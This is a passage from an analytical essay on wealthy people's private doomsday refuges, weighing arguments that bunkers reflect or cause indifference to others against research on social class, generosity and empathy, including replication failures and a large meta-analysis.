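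McHugh may not have been entirely serious. Keane (2023), writing in the same magazine, raises the possibility that he was writing satire and notes that the editors guessed he would be the first to step aside at his own shelter door. But in a second article, published in November, McHugh admitted that his approach to a crisis of conscience had been somewhat technical. During a discussion of public shelters, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, remarked that the government could station Father McHugh with a machine gun at each one.

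McHugh's reasoning applies to a family in a small, bare shelter, but much less to the owner of the $8.3 million model with a pool and a bowling lane. That owner plainly has room to spare and, by McHugh's own rule, could safely admit many people. A billionaire could also follow his advice about building next door. The cheapest Oppidum bunker costs $10 million, which would buy 250 of the $40,000 steel shelters, enough for about 1,000 people if each held a family of four.

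### Judging owners by what they buy

Dun's remark about the mole-hole is a claim about character, and the little evidence from 1961 doesn't support it. Time reported that most owners said they would take in as many neighbours as they could before locking the door. Customers told contractors that they felt ashamed, or that they knew a shelter sounded selfish but had a family to look after. Indifferent people don't usually feel ashamed. Customers also insisted on secrecy, and a Milwaukee firm advertised its unmarked trucks. Shame would explain the secrecy, but so would McHugh's advice to hide the entrance from people who might want to come in.

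The main reply to the character claim is that a purchase doesn't show the buyer's motive, since a misanthrope and a devoted parent might order the same air filter. An owner's plans for other people are more revealing. The men Rushkoff met in the desert discussed making their guards wear disciplinary collars, which is much better evidence of a lack of concern than owning a bunker. JC Cole, who was looking for investors in his armed farms, was troubled by the thought of a hungry mother at his gate. Rushkoff thinks most wealthy preppers are less interested in preventing such dilemmas than in "simply keeping them out of sight", but he offers no evidence about most of them.

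Defenders also point out that a person can prepare for collapse and still give money away. Henry, the AI researcher with the positive-pressure tent, gave away a third of his income. His case shows that a caring person might build a shelter, which few critics would deny. Critics could more plausibly claim that shelter owners are less generous on average, and one example isn't enough to settle that.

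### Fleeing a danger they helped to make

Rushkoff's own theory is that the five men were trying to work out whether they could earn enough money to protect themselves from the damage they did by earning it. He calls this the "insulation equation" and compares them to someone trying to build a car that can outrun its own exhaust.

Rushkoff calls the wider outlook "the Mindset". Its followers believe that technology can solve any problem and that the winners can leave everyone else behind. Pollen (2024), in *Why Billionaires Are Obsessed With the Apocalypse*, explains that Rushkoff traces it to the Enlightenment and the scientific revolution, when people came to see progress as unstoppable and the planet as a store of resources. Rushkoff also describes a "dumbwaiter effect", named after the small food lift in Thomas Jefferson's house. Its purpose was to keep Jefferson's guests from seeing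 the enslaved people who served their dinner, although it appeared to save labour. Rushkoff argues that a lot of modern technology similarly hides the harm it does from the people who benefit. A refuge would then be the last step, in which the owner also hides from the harm.

The theory fits the AI industry best. Ilya Sutskever proposed a bunker to protect against a technology his own company was racing to build, and Sam Altman, who runs that company, has listed an attack by AI among the threats that worry him. The theory would also fit an oil executive who bought high ground in New Zealand. It fits most other cases badly. Technology investors didn't create the earthquake risk from the San Andreas fault, and the retired detective who keeps a year's food in a South Dakota bunker didn't cause any of the catastrophes he is preparing for.

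Even where the theory fits, the main wrong is creating the danger, not preparing a refuge from it. Suppose a factory owner pollutes a river and drinks bottled water. He does wrong by polluting the river, and giving up the bottled water would help nobody. The bottled water does show that he knows the river is dirty, so he can't plead ignorance. Sutskever's bunker is similar evidence that he knows about the dangers of AI. But someone who makes a dangerous product has a duty to make it safer or stop making it, and could meet that duty while keeping the bunker.

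Rushkoff (2025) goes further in *The Intentional Collapse*, arguing that the rich have lost faith in the economy and expect food and energy to run short. He says they pay for propaganda denying climate change to gain time for their own preparations, and support policies that speed up the collapse so that they will own what remains. He calls this a "controlled demolition".

Rushkoff's evidence is thin. He describes private conferences where companies that fund climate denial hear presentations about rising seas and the housing market. That would show hypocrisy about the science, but any sensible lender wants to know which houses will flood, even if it doesn't want the flood to happen. He also recalls that the men in the desert felt "utterly powerless to influence the future", which fits poorly with the idea that they could demolish a national economy on purpose. He asks why anyone would rather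 be extremely rich in an awful world than quite rich in a happy one, and answers that they don't believe the happy one is possible. The theory therefore depends on a belief that he attributes to a whole class after meeting a few of its members.

The writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor make the most political version of the argument in *The rise of end times fascism* (2025). Their examples of bunkers include Elon Musk's plans for Mars, private city-states such as Próspera in Honduras, and whole countries that shut out migrants and seize resources. They argue that the far right and some technology billionaires are both betting that most people are doomed and a chosen few can survive. They write that the powerful are preparing for an end that "they themselves are frenetically accelerating". In their view, relying on a bunker betrays "our duties to one another".

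They also describe how public neglect and private preparation could feed each other. The Trump administration has attacked the public bodies that protect people from disease, unsafe food and disasters, which gives both rich and poor people a better reason to prepare. This is a reasonable point and doesn't require a secret plan. However, it makes prepping a result of the cuts, while the disconnect argument holds only if the refuge is a sign or a cause of neglect.

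Klein and Taylor would have to match particular people who have refuges with particular harms to show that those preparing for a collapse are the ones accelerating it. Their examples of the two groups overlap only loosely. Musk's team cut government agencies, but his refuge is Mars, where nobody can live yet. Mark Zuckerberg has a shelter, but Klein and Taylor don't link him to the cuts. They show that a number of powerful people share an outlook and some political allies, but not that anyone neglected a public danger because they had somewhere to hide from it.

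Klein and Taylor criticise Vice President JD Vance for similar thinking. He has appealed to *ordo amoris*, a medieval Christian idea that people should love their family first, then their neighbours and fellow citizens, and then everyone else. Klein and Taylor take this to mean that people owe nothing to anyone outside their own bunker, but a parent can put their children first and still owe a great deal to strangers. McHugh relied on much the same ranking in 1961, when he gave priority to the people "most closely bound to you in justice and charity".

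### Exit, voice and bottled water

The incentive claim doesn't depend on anyone's character. Its classic source is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman. He argued that people who are unhappy with a firm or a public service can either leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Loyalty makes them stay longer and complain first. Exit often works well, because a shop that loses customers has to improve. But Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways kept running badly despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and public money protected the railways from the lost business.

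Public schools can decline in the same way if the most demanding parents take their children out. Hirschman added that these parents can't leave completely, since they still live among people those schools educated. Refuge owners can't leave completely either, because they depend on public order every day until it breaks down.

According to Klein and Taylor, Peter Thiel and the investor Balaji Srinivasan have turned "exit" into a principle that wealthy people may walk away from taxes and regulations. The German edition of their essay, *Aufstieg des Endzeitfaschismus*, calls this a distorted reading of Hirschman. That seems right, because Hirschman explained when exit does harm as well as when it helps.

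Robert Reich, who later became US labor secretary, applied a similar idea to the rich in a 1991 essay on the "secession of the successful". He argued that the top fifth of American earners were moving into areas with their own guards, clubs and good schools, and were becoming less willing to pay for everyone else's. The people he described were professionals rather than billionaires, and they were withdrawing only to comfortable suburbs.

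Andrew Szasz, a sociologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC), extended the idea to shopping. A normal quarantine isolates sick people to protect everyone else. In what Szasz calls an "inverted quarantine", the danger is everywhere and people try to isolate themselves from it. His examples in *A Sociological Critique of Bottled Water Consumption* (2006) are gated communities, home schooling and water filters. He developed the argument in his 2007 book, *Shopping Our Way to Safety*. A person who worries about pollution buys bottled water, feels safer and stops pressing for clean rivers. Szasz calls this "political anesthesia", according to a UCSC article also titled *Shopping Our Way to Safety*.

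Buying protection from a danger can make people worry less about it even if the product doesn't work. Americans were paying about 1,000 times as much for bottled water as for tap water, although the rules for bottled water were looser. A refuge could have the same effect. Rushkoff told PopSci that one of the men in the desert planned an underground heated pool with artificial sunlight. When Rushkoff asked how he would keep it chlorinated once supply chains had collapsed, the man took out a notebook and wrote something about supplies. If such an owner trusts his refuge too much, he has less reason to prevent the disaster and little protection from it. Kim Stanley Robinson, who wrote a series of novels about settling Mars, has said the same of Musk's plans for Mars. He calls them a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they think they won't suffer the consequences.

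Szasz used the shelters of 1961 as his main historical case. He took the fact that hundreds of thousands of people built shelters, rather than millions, as evidence that Americans had considered the inverted quarantine and rejected it. He credits that decision with helping to bring about later U.S.-Soviet arms-control agreements, because people who couldn't hide from a nuclear war had more reason to demand that their government avoid one. Paul Schilpp, a philosopher and Methodist minister, had similarly told Time that the immorality began when people thought they could protect themselves from all-out nuclear war.

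Americans probably did not refuse shelters for the sake of peace, or mainly on moral grounds. American Heritage mainly credits the clergy for the refusal, but its figures suggest that few people were going to build anyway. By early October 1961, before the bishops spoke out, for every homeowner who had decided to build a shelter, at least a hundred had done nothing. Officials gave out 260,000 copies of a shelter manual in Cook County, Illinois, which had 3.5 million people, but only 19 residents had applied for a permit by 19 November. A civil defence official who inspected 30 home shelters found that 27 failed the minimum standard. Scientists also warned that a firestorm could turn shelters into ovens, and the Berlin crisis eased.

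The link to arms control is weaker still. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments shortly before they agreed to limit nuclear tests, and we can't know what would have happened if Americans had built many shelters. Jeremy Lott, who reviewed Szasz's book in "Shop Till You Drop?" for *The New Atlantis*, suggests that Soviet leaders may have been alarmed to see Americans building shelters, which would reverse the argument. He has no more evidence for this than Szasz has for his version. Lott also points out that people who built in secret would be missing from the count.

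There is better evidence that the quarrel over private shelters changed what the government offered. When *America* republished McHugh's essay, its editors noted that historians such as Arthur Schlesinger believed the essay had made President Kennedy reconsider backyard shelters and direct people to public buildings instead. Bishop found that most citizens questioned the value of private protection over communal survival. Many Americans had seen what private protection would involve, including the machine gun at the hatch, and they responded to this offer of what Hirschman calls exit with what he calls voice, by objecting loudly.

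### Patients who go private

Researchers have tested the incentive claim on health care, where many people pay for a private alternative to a public service. *Is there a 'Secession of the Wealthy'?* (Costa-Font and Jofre-Bonet, 2008) used a survey of 15,000 people in Catalonia from the early 1990s. About 19% had bought their own private health insurance. They still paid taxes for the public system and relied on it in emergencies, but they could get planned care faster.

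The survey asked people how much the public system needed to change, and Costa-Font and Jofre-Bonet counted anyone who answered "completely" as not supporting it. Almost 9% of the privately insured gave that answer, compared with 5% of the whole sample, which implies about 4% of everyone else. People who already dislike the public system are more likely to buy insurance, so this gap alone is weak evidence that insurance reduces support. The two economists therefore used statistical models that treat buying insurance and supporting the public system as linked, and they allowed for income and the price of insurance. They still found that buying insurance reduced support.

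Even so, more than nine in ten of the privately insured didn't want the system completely changed. The question is also a rough measure, since a person might want complete change because the public hospitals need more money. In a Spanish poll from 2000, 90% opposed holding down health spending and 67% thought people should be able to add private insurance. At least 57% must have held both views, so most Spaniards saw no conflict between a well-funded public system and additional private insurance.

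Busemeyer and Iversen (2020), in *The Welfare State with Private Alternatives*, worked out why richer people in particular might turn against a public service. In their model everyone pays the same share of income in tax and gets the same benefit. A person's preferred tax rate is

t = (a − p(a + r)) / (1 + a)

where a is how much the service matters compared with other spending, p is the share of income the person spends on a private alternative, and r is their income divided by the average.

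Suppose a is 0.25. If nobody can buy a private alternative, p is zero and everyone wants a tax rate of 20%, whatever their income. Now suppose people spend 5% of their income on the alternative. Someone on an average income wants a tax rate of 15%, someone on twice the average wants 11%, and someone on four times the average wants 3%. That last person can match the whole public benefit with 5% of their income, so the tax is a poor deal for them. A billionaire could match it with a tiny fraction of 1%.

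Busemeyer and Iversen tested the model against a 2006 opinion survey covering up to 20 rich countries. As predicted, rich and poor disagreed less about public benefits in countries that directed them mainly to the poor. In the model, better-off people keep supporting a basic safety net because no company sells insurance against poverty. But the survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't show that private services changed people's views, and Busemeyer and Iversen call their test preliminary. They also cite earlier research in Spain and Sweden that found public services were still widely popular alongside private ones. Another Swedish study found that people who had used private services became more supportive of further privatisation.

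Cause and effect can run the other way, from distrust to exit. In *The Profits of Distrust*, Manuel Teodoro, Samantha Zuhlke and David Switzer argue that failing tap water makes Americans lose trust in government and buy bottled water, even where the tap water is safe. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, notes that the buyers are often the people least able to afford it. The same may be true of some refuge owners, such as those who concluded from Hurricane Katrina that the state couldn't protect them.

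These studies all concern ordinary patients and customers, who use the private alternative regularly. A refuge stands empty until a collapse, and until then its owner needs the police, the roads and the power grid as much as anyone. Owning one might weaken support for public shelters or emergency stores, but there is less reason to expect it to change an owner's views on schools or hospitals. But billionaires have far more political influence than patients in Barcelona, so even a small loss of interest among them could matter.

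The reply about fire insurance has the same problem. People who insure their houses still want fire engines, because insurance pays for repairs but doesn't rescue anyone. But a refuge and a public shelter do the same job, so a closer comparison is a household that hires its own fire crew. Such a household might well vote against a higher tax for the public one. Preventing a war is different again, because it protects the refuge owner's business, friends and ordinary life, which a bunker can't do.

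Lott gives an example of people combining private protection with public action. When scientists discovered that the ozone layer was thinning, health campaigns told people to wear sun cream, a form of inverted quarantine, but governments also restricted the chemicals responsible. Lott argues that if Szasz were right that private protection dulls the demand for public action, governments would only have promoted more sun cream. But sun cream gives only partial protection, and nobody thought it would save the food chains at the poles. The example suggests that private protection does little harm to public action when people know its limits, so a refuge owner who expects the refuge's machinery to fail may be more willing to support public action than one who trusts it.

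### Who gets to survive

In 1961 the Kennedy administration drafted a pamphlet on surviving a nuclear attack that suggested, among other things, taking a boat out to sea. John Kenneth Galbraith, an economist who was then ambassador to India, told Kennedy that the pamphlet was "a design for saving Republicans and sacrificing Democrats", since few members of the car workers' union owned a cabin cruiser.

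Galbraith was objecting to government advice, and a government owes its citizens equal protection in a way that a private buyer doesn't. Money already buys safer cars and better medical care, and most people accept this to some degree. A critic can consistently object to all of these advantages, but then a refuge is only one example among many. Nobody else becomes safer if a billionaire goes without a bunker, so fairness is a better argument for building public shelters than for closing private ones.

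Defenders of private preparation argue that it helps everyone, because a family with its own food and water leaves more for others. This is plausible for a week without power, and is a good reason for ordinary households to keep some tinned food. The argument has little to do with a permanent collapse, because there would be no rescuers whose workload preparation could reduce.

Health care again offers a partial test. Patients who go private free up places in public hospitals, but private clinics also take doctors and nurses who might otherwise work in the public ones. Researchers at a Norwegian university studied which effect was larger. They found that the spread of private health insurance worsened the population's health over time and that the people with the least education suffered, according to Norwegian SciTech News.

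A refuge that needs only concrete and tinned food takes very little from the public, but one that also needs skilled people takes more. Cole wanted at least one doctor and one dentist at each of his farms. In an epidemic, that doctor would be behind the fence treating a few investors and their families, and the nearest hospital would have one doctor fewer.

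## Studies of wealth, empathy and generosity

Large studies have found that better-off people are, if anything, slightly more generous than others. Earlier, much smaller studies supported the idea that wealth makes people less caring, which is sometimes assumed by critics who think refuge owners care less about other people. Researchers still disagree about whether richer or poorer people are better at reading others' feelings.

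Most of these studies measure social class, meaning a person's standing by income, education, occupation or self-rating. In a typical sample, the upper class is made up of graduates with good jobs or students with prosperous parents. Only two of the studies below included people worth millions, and none examined billionaires as a group.

### The early studies

The claim about empathy goes back to *Social Class, Contextualism, and Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus et al., 2010), which tested how well people identify what others feel or think. In the first study, people with less education did better at naming the emotions in photographed faces. In the second, students who placed themselves lower on a ladder of social standing were better at judging the feelings of someone they had just talked to.

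In the third study, the psychologists led students to think of themselves as higher or lower in status, then showed them photographs of people's eyes. Students who felt higher in status were worse at identifying the emotions in the photographs. This result mattered most for the claim about wealth because the psychologists had determined who felt higher in status, rather than the students' upbringing. But feeling higher in status for a few minutes is very different from having money for years.

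The theory behind these studies is that people with resources depend less on others and so notice them less. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) sets out the reasoning before disputing it. In this account, people with little money face more threats and have less control over their lives. They often need help, so they watch how others are feeling, which makes them more compassionate and therefore more generous. A parent who can't afford a childminder, for example, has to notice whether the neighbour is too tired to take the children, while a rich parent can hire someone. If the theory is right, a private refuge is an extreme case, because its owner is paying to manage without other people's help.

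Paul Piff and his colleagues extended the claim from empathy to behaviour. In four experiments in 2010, lower-class participants gave more points to a stranger in a game than higher-class participants did. They also thought people should give a larger share of their salary to charity, trusted a partner with more points and were more willing to help a lab mate who had arrived late.

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies. In the first two, observers stood at road junctions and guessed drivers' class from their cars. Drivers of expensive-looking cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and to keep going when a pedestrian was waiting to cross. In the other five, upper-class participants were more likely to make unethical decisions, take valued goods from others, lie in a negotiation, cheat to win a prize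 and approve of misconduct at work.

A car is a rough guide to class, since some people with little money lease a new BMW and some millionaires drive an old Honda. But the studies used several measures of class and examined several kinds of bad behaviour, and the results were consistent.

### Failed replications

The psychologist Gregory Francis found this consistency suspicious. The seven studies had between about 90 and 274 participants each, too few to detect a modest effect reliably, so some of them should have failed to find one even if it was real. Korndörfer and colleagues report that Francis put the chance of all seven succeeding at 2%, roughly what you would get if each study had a 57% chance of success. He argued that the likely explanation was publication bias, in which researchers or journals leave out results that don't fit. His calculation doesn't show that the effect is false,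 but it makes the seven studies much weaker evidence than they seemed.

Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both driving studies. They preregistered their methods and analysis before collecting data, and made enough observations to detect the original effect. They found no evidence that higher-status drivers behaved worse. FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to reproduce findings from the 2012 paper. Two failed, including the repeat of the driving studies, and the third had mixed results.

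The finding that higher-class people were more willing to lie in a negotiation, which came from a study of 108 participants, also failed to replicate. In *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025) tested 35 claims from this field on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. They preregistered their plan and showed it to the original researchers first. In the negotiation task, participants imagined hiring someone who wanted a long-term job for a position they knew would disappear in six months, and said how likely they were to hide this from the candidate. Higher-class participants were slightly less willing to lie in three countries, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland.

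The same project also tested each step of the theory. The first step mostly held, because people of higher class felt more in control of their lives in every country except India. The results did not support the later steps. People of lower class were more likely to explain events by outside circumstances only in Switzerland. When participants rated the emotion of a person surrounded by others, those of higher class paid more attention to the surrounding faces, not less. People of lower class reported more compassion only in the United States, where the correlation was tiny (about 0.03). When Batruch and colleagues combined the four countries, eight of nine measures of class linked higher class with more compassion.

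They also found that, outside Switzerland, people who rated their own standing highly felt more entitled to special treatment and scored higher for narcissism. In the United States both correlations were about 0.25, far larger than the average link between class and generosity across hundreds of studies. In all four countries, educated people felt colder towards the uneducated than uneducated people did. These results give better grounds for expecting rich people to be entitled than for expecting them to be uncaring. The two can go together, but people who feel entitled can still give generously.

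Among participants who doubted that society was fair, higher class was linked to less compassion and love for others, though only on some measures. Wealthy preppers who have lost faith in their country's institutions might resemble these participants, but believing that a society is unfair isn't the same as believing that it will collapse.

The original claim may have spread easily because people expect better behavior from the rich. In *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards*, 2,110 Americans each read about one unethical act by a person of high or low status. They rated the same act as less acceptable, more harmful and more revealing of how the person would behave in other situations when that person had high status. People may judge shelters the same way, taking a billionaire's bunker as proof of bad character when they would consider it a sensible precaution for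 someone less wealthy.

### Who gives more

Korndörfer and colleagues looked for the effect in large national surveys, mainly from Germany and the United States, instead of small groups of volunteers. Each analysis of donations or volunteering covered about 4,000 to 37,000 people or households. Higher-class people were more likely to donate, gave a larger percentage of their income, volunteered more and said they helped others more in everyday life. In the German survey, 1,421 people also played a game with a stranger, and higher-class players were more trusting and trustworthy. None of the eight studies found the negative effect that the psychologists had reported.

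The result on percentages is surprising because newspapers often report that the poor give away a larger share of their income. One analysis of American data from 2007 found that poor households gave 4.3% of their income to charity and rich ones 2.1%. Both findings can be true because the analysis counted only households that gave something, and poor households are less likely to give at all. In a hypothetical case where a fifth of poor households and four-fifths of rich ones donate, the average across all households would be about 0.9% for the poor and 1.7% for the rich. Poor people who donate may be making a greater sacrifice, but that doesn't make the poor more generous as a group.

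The broadest evidence comes from *Social class and prosociality* (Wu et al., 2025), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 471 earlier studies with 2.34 million participants in 60 societies. It covers both prosocial behaviour (actions that benefit others, such as giving, sharing, volunteering or cooperating) and people's stated intentions to act in these ways. Higher-class people were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065 between social class and prosociality.

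A correlation of 1 would mean that class predicted prosociality perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't help at all. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in prosociality that is associated with class, about 0.4% here. If you divided people into a higher-class half and a lower-class half, about 52% of the higher half would be more prosocial than the typical person, compared with 48% of the lower half. This difference is too small to judge an individual by, and it doesn't support the idea that the rich are especially selfish.

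The link between higher social class and prosocial behavior was stronger when others could see what people did, with a correlation of 0.065, than in private, where it nearly disappeared, at 0.016. In *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025), a statement by the first author's institute, the team suggests that higher-class people may care more about their reputation or be more used to dealing with people outside their own group. The team also warns that only a few studies tested this. Batruch and colleagues tested it directly by asking people to share ten raffle tickets with a stranger, once anonymously and once with their name and city attached. The difference between public and private giving didn't depend on class in any of the four countries.

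The correlation between social class and prosocial behaviour also varied with how researchers measured the behaviour. *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality* gives a correlation of 0.104 when participants, or people who knew them, reported what they had done. When researchers observed the behaviour themselves, the correlation was 0.016, which is too close to zero to be sure it exists.

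Higher-class people probably give more mainly because they can afford to, not because they are kinder. This may explain why the link between income and generosity appears in surveys, which ask about things like a year's donations, but almost disappears in laboratory games, where everyone starts with the same few tickets or coins. Higher-class people may also exaggerate their good deeds, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because parents, teachers and colleagues described participants much as the participants described themselves.

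Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026) suggest in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* that the old theory may still be partly right. They argue that lower-class people feel more connected to others, and so are more willing to help someone in front of them, but have less money to help with. If so, the two effects could offset each other in an average. For their first study, they took the results on actual behaviour from the meta-analysis, which covered about 680,000 people, and sorted them by whether the help was face to face and whether it cost money.

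The table combines their results with those of the meta-analysis. The last column shows the percentage of people in the higher-class half who would be more prosocial than the typical person, assuming bell-shaped distributions. If class made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

| Behaviour | Correlation with class | Higher-class people above the middle |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, including intentions | 0.065 | 52.1% |
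| Reported by the person or someone who knows them | 0.104 | 53.3% |
| Observed by researchers | 0.016 | 50.5% |
| Towards organisations | 0.082 | 52.6% |
| Towards strangers | 0.015 | 50.5% |
| Towards acquaintances | −0.045 | 48.6% |
| Not face to face, costs money | 0.12 | 53.8% |
| Not face to face, costs no money | 0.08 | 52.5% |
| Face to face, costs money | 0.02 | 50.6% |
| Face to face, costs no money | 0.02 | 50.6% |

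Higher-class people help more than lower-class people, and the difference is largest when they give money at a distance, such as by donating to a charity. It almost disappears when the person in need is present. This partly supports Stark and colleagues, but their theory also implies that poorer people should help more when help is free and face to face, and on average they don't.

Their second study used 16,368 survey responses from 8,525 Germans. Higher-class people were happier with their income, and people who were happier with it gave a larger share to charity. Lower-class people felt that their lives depended less on themselves, and people who felt this way spent slightly more time caring for someone who needed it. But through this link, a large rise in class (a little more than one standard deviation) went with only about 11 seconds less care a day. The measure was also poor, because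 a person can feel that life is out of their control without feeling close to anybody.

The third study was an experiment with 958 people recruited online. Each received either 50 cents or $2 and could share it with a partner who had nothing. Half could keep the rest regardless, while the other half knew that the partner could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People with $2 shared 68 cents on average, and people with 50 cents shared 20 cents. Stark and colleagues take this as evidence that resources increase giving, but the $2 group gave away a smaller share of its money, 34% compared with 40%.

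People also shared more when the partner could reject the offer, 52 cents on average instead of 36. Depending on someone may make people feel closer to them, as the theory predicts, or people may have shared more to avoid losing their own money. Either explanation gives some support to the worry that refuge owners will do less for others once they need them less, although the public can't punish a billionaire's meanness immediately, as a partner in an online game can.

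The participants' real social class made no clear difference to how much they shared, though class may affect how much time people give. *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* (Ellwood, 2022) reports on a study in which higher-status people were more generous with money but less so with time. This is roughly what one would expect of people who are busy and can easily afford to donate.

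These studies give little reason to expect a rich refuge owner to treat a hungry stranger at the gate better or worse than a poor one would. But they are about small favours and donations, and someone who gives a stranger raffle tickets may act very differently when food is running out. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis also come from rich Western countries, as PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* points out, and many are correlational, so they can't show that becoming rich makes anyone more generous.

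### Reading other people's feelings

Generous people aren't necessarily empathic. Someone can set up a monthly donation and never think about the people it helps. Empathic accuracy, the ability to read others' feelings, also differs from empathic concern, which means caring about how others feel. A good salesman may read customers' feelings well and only want their money. The disconnect argument is about concern, but accuracy is easier to test because answers can be marked right or wrong.

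The claim about accuracy has held up better than the claims about selfishness. Engstrom and Laurin tested it on a large, nationally representative sample in *Lower social class, better social skills* (2023), a registered report, which means a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before anyone knew the results. People with lower incomes, and people who saw themselves as lower in rank, were better at recognising what others thought and felt. Education made no difference, although Kraus and colleagues had used it to measure class in their first study.

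They also found that class in childhood predicted accuracy at reading people better than class in adulthood did. If that is because people learn the skill early, a founder who grew up poor should still be good at it after selling a company for a billion dollars, and one who grew up rich might never have been very good at it. Buying a refuge at 45 would also be unlikely to affect the skill much.

*Higher social class is associated with higher contextualized emotion recognition accuracy* (Kafetsios, Hess and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. In the Czech Republic and then in 12 cultural groups across Europe, North America and Asia, people who rated their own status higher recognised emotions more accurately. Most earlier tests had shown a single face or only the eyes, while this one showed a person among other people. Kafetsios and colleagues think higher-status people did well because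 they concentrated on the main person and ignored the others. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the four-country project, where the surrounding faces influenced higher-class people more. The paper also cites other failed attempts to repeat the original finding, and a review of many studies that found no clear link between status and recognising emotions.

The result therefore seems to depend on the test. Judging someone's feelings from a photograph of their eyes is an unusual task, and picking one face out of a group is only a little closer to ordinary life.

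*Lower social class individuals show greater physiological attunement during interactions* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Jacinth Tan, Tessa West and Wendy Berry Mendes of 130 pairs of strangers from the San Francisco Bay Area. Some pairs were of similar class and others of very different class. They chatted, played a word game and took turns at public speaking while sensors recorded how their hearts responded to stress. The responses of lower-class people followed their partner's more closely, whatever the partner's class. People also fidgeted less and spoke more clearly with a lower-class partner, but said they preferred partners of their own class.

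This is the best recent support for the idea that people with less money pay closer attention to others, and it comes from the region where many wealthy preppers live. But attention isn't necessarily concern, since a person may watch a stranger closely out of nervousness, and Tan connects the result with evidence that lower-class people are generally more vigilant. The researchers also expected wealthier people to dominate the conversation, but they didn't.

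*Helping People in Times of Need Cultivates Empathy Over Time* (2026) proposes that people with less money run into more difficulties, help others so that others will help them later, and become more empathic through helping. It reports three studies of between 500 and 915 people, one of which measured helping every month for a year. Wealthier people had fewer difficulties and helped less. Helping less went with less empathic concern, but only among people who didn't help very much. Among those who helped a lot, more helping went with falling empathy, perhaps because they were worn out.

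Wealth could reduce empathy by reducing how often people help others, even if rich people are no less empathic overall, because wealth may increase empathy in other ways. If this explanation is right, rich people lose some empathy because fewer people ask them for help, not because of the money itself. A refuge would then affect its owner's empathy only if it further reduced how often they helped other people. An empty bunker in Kansas is unlikely to do that, but a move to a guarded island could, because neighbours with staff rarely need someone to mind their children or drive them to hospital.

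### People with millions

The most convincing study of wealthy people, *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021), observed their behavior without asking them any questions. The economists chose 180 expensive homes and 180 cheap ones in a Dutch city and put a letter addressed to someone else through each door. The households in the expensive homes had an average wealth of about €2.5 million, more than 90 times that of the others. The envelope was thin enough to show a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, along with either cash or a bank card that only the grandson could use. The economists counted how many letters people sent on to the grandson.

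| Contents | Sent on by rich households | Sent on by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 77% | 28% |
| Card that only the grandson could use | 86% | 48% |
| Both together | 81% | 38% |

The participants didn't know they were in a study, so they had no reason to impress a researcher. Rich people may have returned the cash because €20 meant little to them, but that can't explain why they also returned the card more often, since it was worthless to whoever found it.

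Money troubles explain part of the gap. Poor households returned fewer letters the longer it had been since payday, while the date made no difference to rich households. After allowing for this and for the distance to a postbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found a gap of 31 percentage points for the card. They also checked whether postmen were stealing the letters and whether poorer people didn't know how to send them on, but neither explained the gap. Some poor households received a version in which the grandson was struggling to pay his bills, but they returned it about as often as the usual one.

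Forwarding a letter takes about three minutes, and a person may do it out of orderliness without feeling anything for the grandfather. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that rich people are less willing to do a small, anonymous favour, but it doesn't show what they would do if the favour required a larger sacrifice. The economists stress that they tested one kind of favour in one city.

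In *Giving behavior of millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy asked people with at least €1 million in the bank to divide a sum of money with someone on a low income. The millionaires gave more than any group in earlier studies of this kind. They also gave more when the other person had to accept whatever they offered than when that person could reject the offer, the reverse of the result in the online experiment with 958 people. Perhaps they saw the first situation as charity and the second as a negotiation. Such games involve sums that a millionaire would hardly miss, and the participants knew that researchers were watching.

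Even these people were far less wealthy than the owners of the most expensive refuges. A full-floor flat at the Survival Condo would cost the average rich household in the Dutch experiment roughly everything it owned, and Mark Zuckerberg's fortune is about 80,000 times as large as that household's. This research doesn't show whether the pattern continues at that level of wealth. It might reverse, since a billionaire can go for years without needing a favour from anyone they don't employ.

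### Testing refuge owners

None of these studies compares refuge owners with equally rich people who have no refuge. The well-off are slightly more generous on average, but the people who buy refuges may be an unusual minority. They could be much less caring than other rich people, or just more anxious.

A researcher could compare someone who leases a $35,000 bunker with someone of similar wealth who spent the same amount on a caravan or a boat. Both would take a test of empathic accuracy, answer questions about their concern for others, and play a giving game with enough money at stake to matter to them. For very rich owners, the researcher could also use tax filings, because American private foundations have to disclose their grants. Gifts that people make privately wouldn't appear in these filings, so they would understate some owners' generosity.

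Testing people before and after they buy a refuge would show whether they change, but not why. Customers who have paid for a shelter but not yet received it, such as those who ordered Ulrik Horn's pathogen shelters in advance, would make a useful comparison because they also wanted one. If owners were less caring than their matches before they bought, buying a refuge would reflect their character. If they changed only after it arrived, and the customers still waiting didn't, the refuge would be the more likely cause.

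The main difficulty in studying bunker owners is finding enough of them. Reliably detecting a correlation as small as 0.065 takes about 1,900 participants, but the Vivos site in South Dakota has leased only about 190 bunkers, and the Survival Condo has 12 flats. If every Vivos leaseholder took part, along with an equal number of people without bunkers, the study could reliably detect a correlation of about 0.14. A correlation of that size would mean that roughly 56% of owners were less caring than the typical participant, compared with 44% of the others. The study could therefore test whether bunker owners are strikingly callous, but it would probably miss a difference as small as those psychologists usually find between social classes. Most Vivos leaseholders are also middle-class, so the result would be weak evidence about billionaires.

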